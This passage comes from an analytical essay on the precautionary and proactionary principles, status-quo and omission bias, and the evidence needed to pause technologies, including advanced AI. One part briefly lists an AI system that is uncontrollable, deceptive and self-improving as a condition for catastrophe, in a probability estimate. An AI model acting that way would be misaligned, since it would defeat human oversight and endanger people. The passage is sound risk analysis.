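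Even so, a rough calculation suggests that the error would have to be very large to change the conclusion. By 2011 the world's nuclear plants had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and four reactors, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, had released large amounts of radiation. At that rate, nine reactors would have such an accident about once in 400 years. Each accident would have to kill over 400,000 people for the expected deaths to match 1,100 deaths a year from pollution. If the pollution estimate were five times too high, an accident would still have to kill nearly 90,000. Estimates of the eventual deaths from Chernobyl run from about 4,000 to about 60,000. German reactors were also safer than the one at Chernobyl, though an accident near a large city could be worse than any so far. The calculation leaves out the cost of abandoning contaminated land, which was enormous at Fukushima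 and which people may reasonably consider when deciding about nuclear power.

The versions of the precautionary principle lead to different answers here. Sunstein's strong principle would forbid both the reactors and the coal. Gardiner's would probably not apply, because engineers can estimate the chance of an accident, if only roughly, and the coal deaths are more than people should be willing to ignore. Taleb and colleagues thought ordinary risk analysis could deal with small amounts of nuclear power, as long as any harm would stay local. Under Sachs's version, the result would depend on what the law required the power companies to prove. If they had to prove only that the reactors were safe, the deaths from coal would not have been considered. The Commission's guidelines would have required the German government to compare those deaths with the risk of an accident before closing the plants.

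## The proactionary principle

The philosopher Max More proposed a "proactionary" principle that starts from people's freedom to innovate, whereas precautionary principles start from the harm a technology might do. Under More's principle, anyone who wants to restrict a technology has to justify the restriction and count what people would lose because of it.

The Extropy Institute, which More co-founded, was an early organisation of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. The principle grew out of the institute's Vital Progress Summit in 2004, held in February according to Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle*. The speakers included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey. Participants thought the precautionary principle was biased towards the status quo, by which they meant the world without new technology. They wanted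 new technology to feed billions more people and to relieve disease and ageing.

In the first draft of *The Proactionary Principle*, More listed seven factors for decision-makers to consider. Version 1.2 (*The Proactionary Principle*, 2005), released in July, had ten components. Most of the additions concerned procedure, such as keeping the process open and setting a time to review each decision. In November, More (2005) circulated an "almost-final" version, which added that people should make their own trade-offs where possible. In *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013), he listed only five components. Every version places the burden of proof on those who propose restrictions, though in 2013 More moved this from the list to the preamble.

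### What a restrictor has to show

More wants decision-makers to count the opportunities lost to a restriction as fully as its direct effects. These losses are part of C, the cost of halting, so when they are counted, a halt requires more evidence the more status-quo harm the technology could relieve. The European Commission's guidelines on precaution also require officials to compare the costs of acting and not acting, so More is close to the moderate defenders of precaution on this point.

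More differs from them over the burden of proof. He would consider a restriction only if the possible harm has "both significant probability and severity", but he doesn't say exactly how strong the evidence for a restriction must be. Suppose a regulator takes "significant" to mean a probability of at least 10 per cent. The table applies that minimum to the hypothetical drug, which may kill 40 patients a year, and varies the number of deaths a one-year suspension would cause.

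| Lives lost through a one-year suspension | Threshold without a minimum | Threshold with a 10% minimum | Bayes factor needed from 1%, without a minimum | Bayes factor needed from 1%, with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any risk is enough | 10% | none | 11 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 10% | 2.5 | 11 |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 25% | 25% | 33 | 33 |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 99 | 99 |

The minimum makes no difference if suspending the drug would lead to four or more deaths. If it would lead to fewer, the minimum raises the evidence required, and raises it most when patients would do just as well on the older drug. A fixed burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology therefore adds the most protection when the technology relieves the least harm.

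Suppose a technology would only improve video games but has a 1 per cent chance of killing 50 million people, and a halt would remove half of that risk. The halt would prevent 250,000 deaths on average and cause none, yet the 10 per cent minimum would rule it out. More could reply that 1 per cent is significant when so many lives are at stake. But if the probability that counts as significant falls as the harm grows, he is using the sliding scale that Judge Wright applied to leaded petrol, and the minimum has little effect.

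More also discounts a harm according to how well people could adapt to it, so a catastrophe that kills everyone gets no discount. If doctors could detect the drug's side effect early enough to save half of the 40 patients, the expected harm of continuing would halve and the threshold would rise from 25 to 50 per cent. That is reasonable if doctors can in fact detect it that early. More applies the discount only to activities that also bring benefits, which is odd, because adaptation reduces a harm whether or not the technology is useful.

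But proportionality lowers the evidence needed when a restriction is narrow. More wants any restriction to be as narrow as it can be and still work. He points out that a drug that causes birth defects may be very good for people who are not pregnant. Banning it only for pregnant women loses much less of that benefit than banning it for everyone, so weaker evidence is enough. He also prefers limited experiments to a universal ban. A regulator who follows him should therefore ask for less evidence before restricting a technology to a small trial than before halting it.

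### Equal treatment and the presumption for innovation

Under More's principle, people should judge natural and technological risks on the same basis. He cites the biochemist Bruce Ames, who showed that almost all our exposure to dangerous chemicals is to natural ones, although people mostly fear synthetic ones. More (2006) gives the example of natural fertilisers, which can run off fields and pollute rivers and lakes, yet get less scrutiny than genetically engineered crops that might reduce this pollution.

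This is a good rule for counting harm. A death from a disease is as bad as a death from a drug, so both should count equally in the comparison. But the rule doesn't require the same amount of testing for old and new things. Farmers have centuries of experience with ordinary wheat, and regulators may ask for more data on a new crop because they know less about it, whether or not it is natural.

The presumption in favour of innovation is harder to reconcile with equal treatment. More (2006) describes his principle as biased against neither innovation nor caution. But suppose a halt and the present course would each lead to 100 deaths, on equally good evidence. A regulator who treated the risks equally would have no reason to prefer either, yet under More's burden of proof the technology would go ahead. A presumption that only settled ties like this one would do little harm, but it would rarely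 affect a decision.

One way to defend a stronger presumption is to treat it as a prior. More thinks a literal precautionary principle would have blocked past advances such as aeroplanes, aspirin, X-rays and penicillin, which is toxic to guinea pigs. If most new technologies turn out well, a regulator should begin by thinking the next one is probably safe enough. But More chose technologies that people still value, and a fair count would also include leaded petrol and asbestos. A prior should also vary with the technology. More sets the same burden of proof for someone who proposes a new kind of bicycle and someone who proposes to make a virus more infectious, though the first deserves more trust.

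He might say instead that freedom has value apart from any lives that a technology saves. That would be consistent with treating risks equally, and the loss of freedom would be one of the harms of halting. But his main argument is that we need to protect the freedom to innovate because our survival and well-being depend on it. Those benefits are already included in the forgone opportunities, so also using them to justify a heavier burden of proof would count them twice.

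In the 2013 chapter, More added that the greater the uncertainty, the less justification there is for major changes of policy. This favours letting a legal technology continue, but it also favours keeping a ban that a government has already imposed. More accuses his opponents of a bias towards the world without a technology, but his own advice seems biased towards whatever policy is in force.

### Dangers without precedent

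More gives known and proven threats priority over hypothetical ones. This is a useful reminder, because a disease that is killing people today is easy to neglect when people are arguing about a dramatic possibility. As a rule for decisions, it risks counting probability twice, because a hypothetical danger already gets less weight in the expected number of deaths for being less likely to be real. Suppose a government can either prevent 1,000 certain deaths or remove a 10 per cent chance of 20,000 deaths. The second choice prevents twice as many deaths on average, but a strict priority for proven threats would favour the first.

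The rule can also work against More's own case for new technology, because it should give speculative cures the same low priority as speculative dangers. A disease may be a proven threat while its cure is still hypothetical. More asks decision-makers to account fully for the benefits of technological advances, while admitting that nobody can foresee them all.

A danger without precedent is hypothetical until it happens. Before 2005, a brain infection caused by natalizumab was only a possibility. Three cases made it a known threat, and although some patients had already been harmed, the FDA and the manufacturer could still act to protect the rest. If the first case would kill everyone, officials can have only indirect evidence, such as laboratory results, near misses and an understanding of how the disaster might happen. More's list of priorities does not make clear how to rank such a danger.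 He ranks immediate threats above distant ones and more certain threats above less certain ones, which would put it low on the list. He also ranks irreversible harm above transient harm, which would put it at the top, and he does not say which criterion matters most.

He does recommend explicit forecasting methods, including reference-class forecasting, in which people predict an outcome from what happened in similar cases. For superintelligence, the forecast depends on which cases are chosen, and people who disagree about AI will disagree about that choice. No earlier technology has wiped out humanity, but many species have suffered when a more capable species arrived.

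In the 2013 chapter, More discusses extinction from superintelligent AI, engineered viruses and self-replicating machines. He replies that stopping progress is also risky, because if some groups try to make superbugs, everyone else needs better ways to detect and defeat them. This argument is strong against halting all of biology, but much weaker against halting one dangerous line of research, such as making viruses more infectious, while work on vaccines continues. For AI, the argument's strength depends on whether defenders need the same systems that create the danger.

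In a 2023 essay, More applied his principle to AI and explained a method from the essayist Rohit Krishnan, which is to list eight conditions for an AI catastrophe, including that the system is uncontrollable, deceptive and able to improve itself, and multiply their probabilities. If each condition is 50 per cent likely given the ones before it, the probability of catastrophe is 0.4 per cent. If each is 80 per cent likely, it is 17 per cent, so the result is very sensitive to the estimates used. In *The rise of AI* (2023), David Wood, a writer on future technology, objected that there are many routes to catastrophe, including hacking, design flaws and unforeseen interactions between AI systems, and that their probabilities add up. Ten independent routes with a probability of 0.4 per cent each would give a total of nearly 4 per cent.

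More replied in the comments that he had been uneasy about the multiplication himself, and had instead presented his own list of obstacles to disaster. He accepted that adding makes sense for the full range of AI dangers, but thought his approach still mostly suited the AI doom scenario. Both methods can be correct, because an analyst can multiply the probabilities of the steps along each route and then combine the results for all the routes. Someone who stops after multiplying will underestimate the danger, and a regulator with a threshold of 0.8 per cent would then make the wrong decision.

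### Bolder versions

The sociologist Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska go further than More in their 2014 book *The Proactionary Imperative*. They regard taking risks as part of what makes people human, and want the state to encourage it and to compensate those who are harmed. On this view, the knowledge gained justifies some of the harm of continuing, so a halt needs stronger evidence than it would under More's principle. That is most plausible for volunteers who know the risks, and much less so for people who never agreed to take part. The promise of compensation is also worthless if the experiment kills everyone who could pay or receive it.

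Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, makes a narrower proposal that he calls "permissionless innovation". He argues that people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless somebody makes a compelling case that these will do serious harm, and that society can deal with most problems as they appear. His model is the early commercial internet, where a company could usually correct or withdraw a bad website within days, so waiting for evidence of harm did little damage. Thierer allows exceptions for some immediate and catastrophic dangers. But if a danger has no precedent, compelling evidence may be impossible to produce in time.

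Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, claimed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and called these preventable deaths "a form of murder". Even if he is right that every delay leads to some deaths, it follows only that C is above zero. In the earlier worked example, a two-year halt leads to 200,000 deaths but halves the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 50 million. If the catastrophe is 2 per cent likely without the halt, the halt prevents 500,000 deaths on average, more than twice as many as it leads to. To argue against that halt, Andreessen would need to estimate the danger and show that AI would save lives during those two years.

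More made a similar argument in January 2026, when he debated Yudkowsky online. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), he stressed the risk of not using highly capable AI, since everyone now alive is dying of ageing and AI could help. How much this raises the evidence needed to halt such AI depends partly on whether medicine could progress as far without it. Wood, who works part-time for a foundation that studies longevity, argues that experiments on rejuvenating middle-aged mice could reduce the risk from AI. If such research led to treatments for ageing, people would lose less by waiting for superintelligence.

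### Restrictions that last and errors that cannot be undone

The best argument for a presumption in favour of innovation is that wrongly allowing a technology is easier to notice and correct than wrongly blocking it. When a drug on sale kills patients, doctors can report the deaths and the regulator can withdraw it. When a regulator wrongly keeps a drug off the market, the patients who die look like ordinary victims of their disease. Econlib (2007), defending More, argues that progress people never see is as real a loss as visible damage. Kevin Kelly, who adapted More's principle in The Technium, warns that the harm from inaction may become visible only over time. A regulator who hears only about the harm technology causes will therefore halt too many technologies for too long.

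More also told Wood that regulation need not be harmful in theory but usually is in practice, because agencies have poor incentives and the industries they regulate may capture them. His example was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If he is right, a halt is likely to outlast the reasons for it. If the two-year halt in the worked example has a one in four chance of lasting 20 years, and the extra years do not reduce the danger further, the expected loss rises from 200,000 to 650,000 lives, and the threshold rises from 0.8 to 2.6 per cent.

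This calculation supports asking for stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on how likely the halt is to persist, so a fixed burden of proof is a poor substitute. More's requirement to review each decision would reduce the problem, and a halt that ended automatically unless officials renewed it would reduce it further. The withdrawal of natalizumab ended in little more than a year, partly because patients who had taken the drug knew what they had lost and asked for it back. Nobody campaigns this way for a drug that never existed, so the argument from unseen victims is stronger for new technologies than for those already in use.

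Technologies can also have unseen victims, as leaded petrol and coal plants did. In such cases, a presumption in favour of the technology prolongs the mistake of allowing it.

The argument from correcting mistakes also holds only if people survive to correct them. Max More values learning by acting and objects that precautionary rules forbid trial and error. Wood replies that trial and error suits local harm, from which people can recover and learn, but not global ruin. When the risk is ruin, a mistaken halt is easier to correct than a mistaken decision to proceed, which reverses the usual asymmetry.

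More denies that he wants AI developed as fast as possible without safety measures. He would hold its makers and users accountable through insurance and existing liability law, including product recalls, and he says that some of his proposals would slow development compared with doing nothing. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful about any harm it could afford to pay for. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, even if it causes $100 trillion in damage. Compulsory insurance could cover some of the difference. After an extinction there would be no one to sue the company, so the only remedy is to act before the harm occurs, on evidence that More would have to call hypothetical.

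## Status-quo bias, and moral reasons for treating action and inaction differently

It is a mistake to demand more evidence for a halt simply because it is a change or because somebody has to order it, and psychologists have studied this mistake for decades. But there may be good moral reasons to treat deaths people cause differently from deaths they fail to prevent. If so, the evidence needed for a halt depends on more than how many people would die with and without it.

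### Three biases

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status-quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Omission bias is a preference for harm from inaction over equal or smaller harm from action. Loss aversion is the tendency to give more weight to losing something than to gaining it.

These biases often favour the same choice, but not always. Suppose the invented drug's licence will expire next month unless the regulator renews it. Status-quo bias favours renewal because the drug is on sale now, while omission bias favours letting the licence expire because that takes no action. The effect of loss aversion depends on what the regulator compares the options with. A regulator who starts from today, when patients have the drug, will see the ten deaths caused by taking it away as losses and the 40 deaths this might prevent as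 gains.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. When they described the results as lives saved, 72 per cent chose to save 200 people for certain rather than take a one in three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same results as deaths, only 22 per cent chose the certain option, in which 400 people die. People may likewise react differently to "a halt will lead to 200,000 deaths" and "the technology could save 200,000 lives".

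Halting a technology that is still improving keeps the world closer to how it is today, but somebody has to order the halt. Status-quo bias could therefore favour halting AI, while omission bias favours letting its development continue. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, mention other experiments of theirs in which preserving the status quo sometimes required an action. They found that people cared about whether they had to act rather than whether things stayed the same. If the same is true of AI, these biases on balance favour continuing development over pausing it. But Ritov and Baron add that people in positions of responsibility are sometimes biased towards acting, so a minister might be too quick to order a halt.

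### Measuring status-quo bias

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students, mostly in business schools, a questionnaire about decisions such as how to invest an inheritance. In the neutral version, the student had inherited money and could choose among several investments. In the other versions, much of the inheritance was already in one of these investments, and moving it would cost almost nothing. Each student saw only one version of each question.

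Students usually chose an option more often if it was the status quo. In one question about dividing a budget, 18 per cent of students chose a 70–30 split when the four options were on an equal footing, and 52 per cent chose it when it was the existing policy. Across all the questions, the results roughly fitted a simple formula:

share choosing the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × share choosing it in the neutral version

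So if two options were equally popular in the neutral version, making one the status quo would give it about 59 per cent of the choices. The bias was weaker when people had a strong preference, which suggests it matters most in close decisions. If regulators behaved like these students, a committee evenly split over approving a drug would vote to keep it if it were already on sale.

In another question, students divided scarce water between a town and nearby farms. They were told how much the previous water commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought. When that was 100,000 acre-feet, students gave the town 153,000 on average, and when it was 300,000, they gave it 200,000. This is weaker evidence of bias, because an earlier official's choice may contain useful information. For the same reason, a regulator's reluctance to overturn a predecessor's decision may not be bias.

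The students had no money at stake, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied the health insurance plans that Harvard employees actually chose. Among employees aged 42 to 51, about 43 per cent of those who had joined before 1980 had the traditional Blue Cross plan, compared with 23 per cent of recent joiners. Fewer than 4 per cent of all employees changed plans in a typical year. Some probably had good reason to stay, since changing plans could mean changing doctors.

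In *Revisiting status quo bias*, Xiao, Lam and colleagues later repeated four of the original questions in two preregistered experiments, with 311 and 316 Americans recruited online. They found strong support for the bias in three of the four. The effect is therefore fairly reliable in questionnaires, but its size among officials who study a decision for months is still unclear.

### Deaths from a vaccine and deaths from a disease

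Ritov and Baron asked 53 students to imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the disease completely, but its side effects would kill some children, not necessarily those the disease would have killed. The students had to give the highest death rate from the vaccine that the government should accept in a compulsory programme. Even a vaccine that killed 9 in 10,000 would kill one fewer child in every 10,000 than the disease. But 23 per cent of the students would accept no deaths from the vaccine, and 57 per cent answered between 1 and 8. Only 9 per cent answered 9 or more.

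A second experiment asked 28 students both about vaccinating their own child and about a law requiring vaccination. On average, they would vaccinate their own child if the vaccine killed no more than about 5.5 in 10,000 children, as if a death from the vaccine were 1.8 times as bad as a death from the disease. They accepted about 7 deaths in 10,000 when the vaccine had no side effects but sometimes failed to prevent the disease, even though a given death rate meant the same risk to the child in both cases.

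Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute whether research like this has shown either an omission or a bias. One reason for doubt is that a parent who decides against a vaccine has still made a decision. Another is that the answer that saves the most lives is near the top of the scale the students used, so careless answers would mostly look like reluctance to vaccinate. But careless answers don't explain why the same students accepted more deaths from a vaccine that failed than from one with side effects. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated a 1991 study and found that people still judge harm through action to be worse than the same harm through inaction, which supports the wider idea of omission bias.

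Ritov and Baron also found that reminding people of missing information made them more reluctant to act, even though the information was impossible to get. They told some students that all the deaths from the vaccine would occur among 100 susceptible children in every 10,000, and that no test could identify these children. The overall risk was the same, but the average death rate students would accept for their own child fell from 5.5 to about 4.4. Telling students about a group susceptible to the disease made no significant difference.

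This matters for halts because the evidence is never complete. A regulator considering a suspension may notice every gap in the evidence about the suspension's effects and overlook equally large gaps in the evidence about letting the technology continue. As with the survey of the valley, waiting is useful only if somebody can fill the gaps.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status-quo bias. If people think that either increasing or reducing some quantity would have bad consequences overall, they should explain why the present level is better than anything slightly higher or lower. Most levels are not better than all those near them, so without a good explanation there is reason to suspect bias.

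Their example is a safe treatment that would make everyone more intelligent. Many people who object to its effects on society would also object to making everyone less intelligent, so they have to explain why the current level of intelligence is already about right.

The double reversal test addresses the objection that the change itself would be too disruptive. Suppose a poison enters the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain, and a permanent gene therapy would raise intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Most people would use the therapy. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so people will become cleverer than they were at the start. Almost nobody would want to put more poison in the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would probably have been good even without the poison, since the result would be the same.

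The simple test also applies to a technology pause. Suppose ministers reject a proposal to delay a technology by a year because they think the delay would do more harm than good. They should then ask whether it would be good to bring the technology forward by a year, perhaps with subsidies. If they also reject that, they think the present pace is about right. This would be a surprising coincidence, because companies set the pace to compete with one another, and nobody chose it for the good of society.

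Someone who wants AI as soon as possible passes the test, and so does someone who wants a long delay. We therefore can't use the test to decide whether Andreessen or Yudkowsky is right. It challenges only people who are comfortable with the present pace.

Checking for status-quo bias can also help a government choose the length of a pause. The open letter of March 2023 asked for at least six months. A government that favours exactly six months should be able to say why five or seven would be worse. A good answer would tie the length to something the pause is meant to achieve, such as completing a set of safety tests. Once a pause is in force, it becomes the status quo, and officials may extend it for that reason alone. To check for this, they can ask whether they would order the same pause today if the technology were not already on hold.

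There are several ways to meet the challenge, and one is to point to transition costs. Bostrom and Ord accept that the United States might reasonably keep its old units of measurement even if the metric system is better, because switching would be so expensive. A pause has transition costs too, since a government must write rules and inspect laboratories, and companies may lose staff and investors. A one-week pause would involve many of these costs and achieve almost nothing. Not pausing at all could therefore be better than pausing very briefly, even if pausing for a year would be better still.

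Another reply is that changing anything is risky. Bostrom and Ord answer that uncertainty alone is no reason to prefer the status quo, because the results could also be better than expected. It is a reason only if the expected harm of the change is greater than the expected benefit. The argument from risk also doesn't clearly support the present course for AI, since systems keep becoming more capable. A person who fears unfamiliar changes has some reason to preserve today's capabilities rather than today's rate of progress.

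Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord missed another way to meet the burden of proof, and that their test is useful in fewer cases than they think. Bostrom and Ord themselves acknowledge that the test needs a quantity that can vary continuously, and that it is less informative about large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain the best level. The test is therefore better for comparing a six-month pause with a seven-month one than for deciding whether to ban a technology for 20 years.

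### Reasons to keep what already exists

A preference for the status quo may not always be a bias. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) distinguishes two reasons for keeping something valuable even when people could replace it with something better. People may value the particular thing, not just the amount of value it contains, or they may value it because of its special relation to them. For example, someone might refuse to demolish a medieval church even if a slightly finer building would replace it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes this preference as "non-absolute".

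Nebel's *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* argues that status-quo bias can be fully rational in some cases, and that a preference for existing valuable things may justify it. The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* argues the opposite, that people are known to be irrationally attached to the status quo and Cohen's principle looks like that attachment turned into a theory. This is a reason to suspect the principle, but it doesn't refute it, since people can be biased towards a true conclusion.

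If Cohen is right, some technologies do harm that a count of deaths and money leaves out. AI might replace crafts, communities or ways of working that people have reason to keep even if the replacements are better. That would reduce the evidence needed to slow AI down. But Cohen's view gives no reason to keep a disease, because a disease has no value to conserve. It also gives some support to seeking a cure in time for current patients, who have value and whom no future person can replace. The view favours caution most when a technology would replace something good, and much less when the technology would mainly relieve status-quo harm.

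### Doing harm and allowing it

Many people think that killing someone is worse than letting someone die. The philosopher Philippa Foot gave the example of a driver hurrying to save five people. The driver is allowed to pass by another person who needs help, because the five would die if the driver stopped. But the driver is not allowed to run over someone trapped on the road, even though in both cases five people live and one dies.

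James Rachels argued in 1975 that the distinction between action and inaction has no moral importance in itself. He imagined two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. One drowns the child in the bath. The other is about to do the same when the child slips, and the man watches him drown without helping. Rachels thought the second man was just as bad as the first. Defenders of the distinction can reply that both men's motives are so wicked that they obscure a difference that matters in other cases.

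Ritov and Baron think that the distinction between action and inaction is usually useful, because people who cause harm directly tend to have worse intentions and to know more about what they are doing. But when the decision-maker knows the results of both options, they think the distinction doesn't matter. If acting kills five people and not acting lets ten die, all drawn at random from the same population, then acting halves each person's chance of dying, so everyone would prefer it. This argument is strong when its conditions hold, but it depends on everyone facing the same chances.

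If the distinction matters, it changes the halting threshold. Suppose a death that the regulator causes is twice as bad as one it allows. For the invented drug, the threshold then depends on which of the regulator's choices counts as causing deaths.

| Which choice counts as doing harm | Halting threshold | Bayes factor needed from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | 25% | 33 |
| Leaving the drug on sale | 12.5% | 14 |
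| Suspending the drug | 50% | 99 |

It isn't obvious which row is right. If the regulator leaves the drug on the market, the manufacturer causes any deaths from side effects, and the regulator seems only to allow them. Suspending the drug is an action, but the disease kills the patients. Someone who wants the distinction to raise or lower the evidence needed for a halt therefore has to defend one description of what the regulator does.

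### Whether delaying a cure harms patients

Commenters had this kind of argument in 2026 under Bostrom's post on when to develop superintelligence. One who opposed heavy regulation of AI argued that if he gets cancer and somebody stops the development of a cure that would have saved him, they have harmed him, even if they call it a lost benefit.

Another commenter replied that patients sue a factory whose pollution gave them cancer, but not a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure or an agency that refuses to fund the work. The first commenter answered that regulation is different because it uses force, which makes it more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head to prevent an operation than like a surgeon choosing another career. The second commenter agreed that threatening the surgeon would harm the patient, but said that force was not the reason, because a surgeon who walked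 away in the middle of an operation would also harm the patient. He or she argued that forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist, not the people whom a later discovery might have helped.

The second commenter then conceded that a patient who dies for lack of a cure does suffer harm, but denied that the regulators are responsible for it. He objected to saying that regulation causes harm, because people expect a better justification for harmful policies than for policies that fail to prevent harm. He did not object to saying that a regulation costs lives.

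The law is weak evidence for treating action and inaction differently, because it may simply reflect the distinction in dispute. Ritov and Baron give the example of two polio vaccines. Courts had held the maker of the Sabin vaccine liable for cases of polio that the vaccine occasionally caused. Nobody had sued the maker of the Salk vaccine, although that vaccine sometimes failed to prevent polio and was less safe overall.

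Opponents of a halt need three premises to show that it harms patients in the stronger sense: that the cure would have arrived in time without the halt, that the patients had a claim not to have others block it, and that the developers were entitled to go ahead. The third is the hardest to establish for AI. A government that stops a surgeon from operating does something terrible, but it may stop an ambulance that would run over a pedestrian on the way to a patient. The opponent of regulation partly recognised this, and said that his case for speeding up AI depends largely on the risk being low.

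Those who give less weight to the harm that continues during a halt need to show that people have no right to benefit from work that others have yet to do, and that blocking this work is more like refusing to fund it than like stopping a surgeon. Both claims are easier to defend for a cure that nobody has discovered than for a drug in use. When natalizumab left the market in 2005, known patients lost a treatment they were already receiving. A pause in AI research might delay a treatment that nobody has designed, for people who are not yet ill.

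Whichever side is right, the deaths that continue without the technology count against halting it. The dispute affects only whether they should count for more or less than deaths the technology causes.

### Whether governments can use the distinction

In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), Sunstein and his fellow legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argued that the distinction between action and inaction does not excuse governments. They started from studies that seemed to show that executions deter murder, including an estimate of 18 fewer murders for each execution. If such studies are right, they wrote, a state that refuses to execute murderers is choosing a policy under which more innocent people die. A private person may have no view about most of the deaths in the world, but a government can't claim to be doing nothing, because it always has some set of laws and must choose between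 it and others.

Their argument applies easily to technology. A government chooses a policy whether it permits a drug or forbids it, and it should count the deaths under both policies. The argument is close to Sunstein's point that regulators face risks whatever they do, but it also concerns responsibility. If it succeeds, only the first row of the table is available to a government.

Carol Steiker, another legal scholar, replied that an execution is a deliberate killing and possibly an unjust punishment. That makes it a different kind of wrong from failing to prevent murders by private citizens, even when a government does both. Her objection is strong against the death penalty but weaker here, because the deaths are an unintended side effect whether a government suspends a drug or leaves a dangerous one on sale.

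A second objection is that if omissions and actions are equivalent, a government is responsible for every death that any law could have prevented, and has no principled reason to respect people's freedom when a restriction would save lives. One can accept part of Sunstein and Vermeule's argument and still avoid this conclusion, because a government can count all the deaths equally while treating the loss of freedom as a separate harm.

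The evidence that executions deter murder also proved much weaker than the early studies suggested. In 2008 Sunstein himself wrote, with the economist Justin Wolfers, that the data did not establish a deterrent effect. This does not refute the moral argument, but it shows that accepting the argument can make bad estimates more dangerous. A government that takes responsibility for the lives a policy might save needs good evidence that the policy would save them, whether the policy is capital punishment, halting a technology or releasing a new one.

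### Who takes the risk and who benefits

Ritov and Baron's argument for ignoring the distinction between action and inaction depends on everyone having the same chance of being harmed or saved. They tested how much this matters by telling students that the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway. The proportion willing to accept a vaccine that killed 9 in 10,000 rose from 9 to 47 per cent. Several students said the difference was whether the vaccine killed children who would otherwise have lived.

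Some students also objected that a government has no right to force parents to give a child something that could be lethal. But compulsion doesn't seem to explain most of the reluctance, because students in the second experiment accepted about the same risk under a compulsory law as when choosing for their own child.

Consent is simplest when the same people knowingly take the risk and receive the benefit, as natalizumab patients did after 2006. The children who breathed lead from petrol had no choice, and many of them gained little from the cars that emitted it.

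Suppose a town has 10,000 people, of whom 500 have a fatal disease. A new technology will cure all 500 if it is safe, but will kill everyone in the town if it is not. If the technology is safe, a permanent halt loses 500 lives. If it is dangerous, the halt saves the 9,500 healthy people, while the patients die either way. The halting threshold, the probability of danger above which a halt saves more lives on average, is therefore 500 divided by 10,000, or 5 per cent. But a patient who will die without the technology would accept almost any risk, while a healthy person who could never catch the disease has no selfish reason to accept any.

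If nobody knew who would get the disease, everyone would have a 5 per cent chance of dying from it, and should accept the technology if its risk were below 5 per cent. Applying the ordinary threshold therefore means treating people as if they did not know whether they would get the disease. This is a reasonable way to be impartial, but it does not mean they have consented.

A government can't require everyone's consent, because one healthy person could then block the technology and one patient could block a halt. Hansson instead suggests that exposing people to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. For example, people accept some danger from other drivers because they gain from being able to travel. On this view, a technology needs better evidence of safety when the people it endangers would share little of the benefit, so its developers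 can reduce that requirement by sharing the benefit more widely.

An AI catastrophe could kill people who have never used AI and had no say in its development. The benefits could also be widespread, since nearly everyone is at risk of disease and ageing, but people who are old or ill now would lose the most from a delay. Bostrom's calculations compare the risk and the benefit for people alive now. Even if the average person would gain from taking the risk, many young and healthy people might reasonably prefer to wait.

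### Where the presumption should lie

In a 2023 post against pausing AI, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that because governments do not pause most new technologies, the burden of proof is on people who want a moratorium. She said they should have to show that its benefits would significantly outweigh its drawbacks.

A commenter objected that this did not follow, because governments may have been wrong not to pause some other technologies, or those technologies may have been much less dangerous. He thought a pause was justified if its expected benefits even slightly outweighed its expected harms.

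One defender of the presumption agreed with this in theory but not in practice, because estimates of costs and benefits are often wrong. He imagined a national leader whose adviser calculates that censoring a radical professor would do slightly more good than harm. Most people would still refuse, since the calculation has probably missed something, such as the effect on other professors. He argued that governments likewise should not ban technologies over abstract arguments about harm unless the evidence is strong or they have studied the question for a very long time.

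The commenter answered with the example of a hungry hunter whose gun is slightly more likely to shoot him than the tiger he needs for food. If that is his best estimate after considering everything, he shouldn't fire. Someone who expects an estimate to be wrong in one direction should correct it, widen the range of uncertainty, and then compare the two sides evenly.

He is right about the logic. Suppose regulators usually estimate twice as many deaths from a suspected side effect as there turn out to be. For the invented drug, the true figure would be 20 deaths rather than 40, and the halting threshold would be 50 per cent rather than 25. A regulator who makes this correction and then demands that the benefits of suspension be twice the harms has corrected the same error twice. But people are often poor at correcting their own estimates, so a simple rule could still work better in practice.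 Anyone who proposes such a rule needs evidence that officials overestimate the benefits of halts more than they overestimate the benefits of technology. Earlier technologies provide useful evidence about this only if AI is sufficiently like them.

The defender also argued that the law did not require a pause, and that anyone who forces others to obey a new rule has to justify it. He asked whether people should have paused bicycles until someone proved them safe. This is a good reason not to restrict people without cause, but the appeal to existing law would also protect a ban once it was in force, as More's rule about uncertainty does. The need to justify force is a better basis for the presumption against restriction, because it does not depend on which law came first. But it is strongest for activities like cycling, where most of the danger falls on people who choose to take it. If an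 AI company's work could kill people who never agreed to the risk, the company also has to justify that risk to them.

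## Evidence standards for approving and suspending medicines

As with natalizumab, medicines regulators want evidence in a drug's favour before they approve it and evidence against it before they suspend it. They make both decisions often enough for researchers to study whether regulators should accept weaker evidence when the disease is worse.

### A different error rate for each disease

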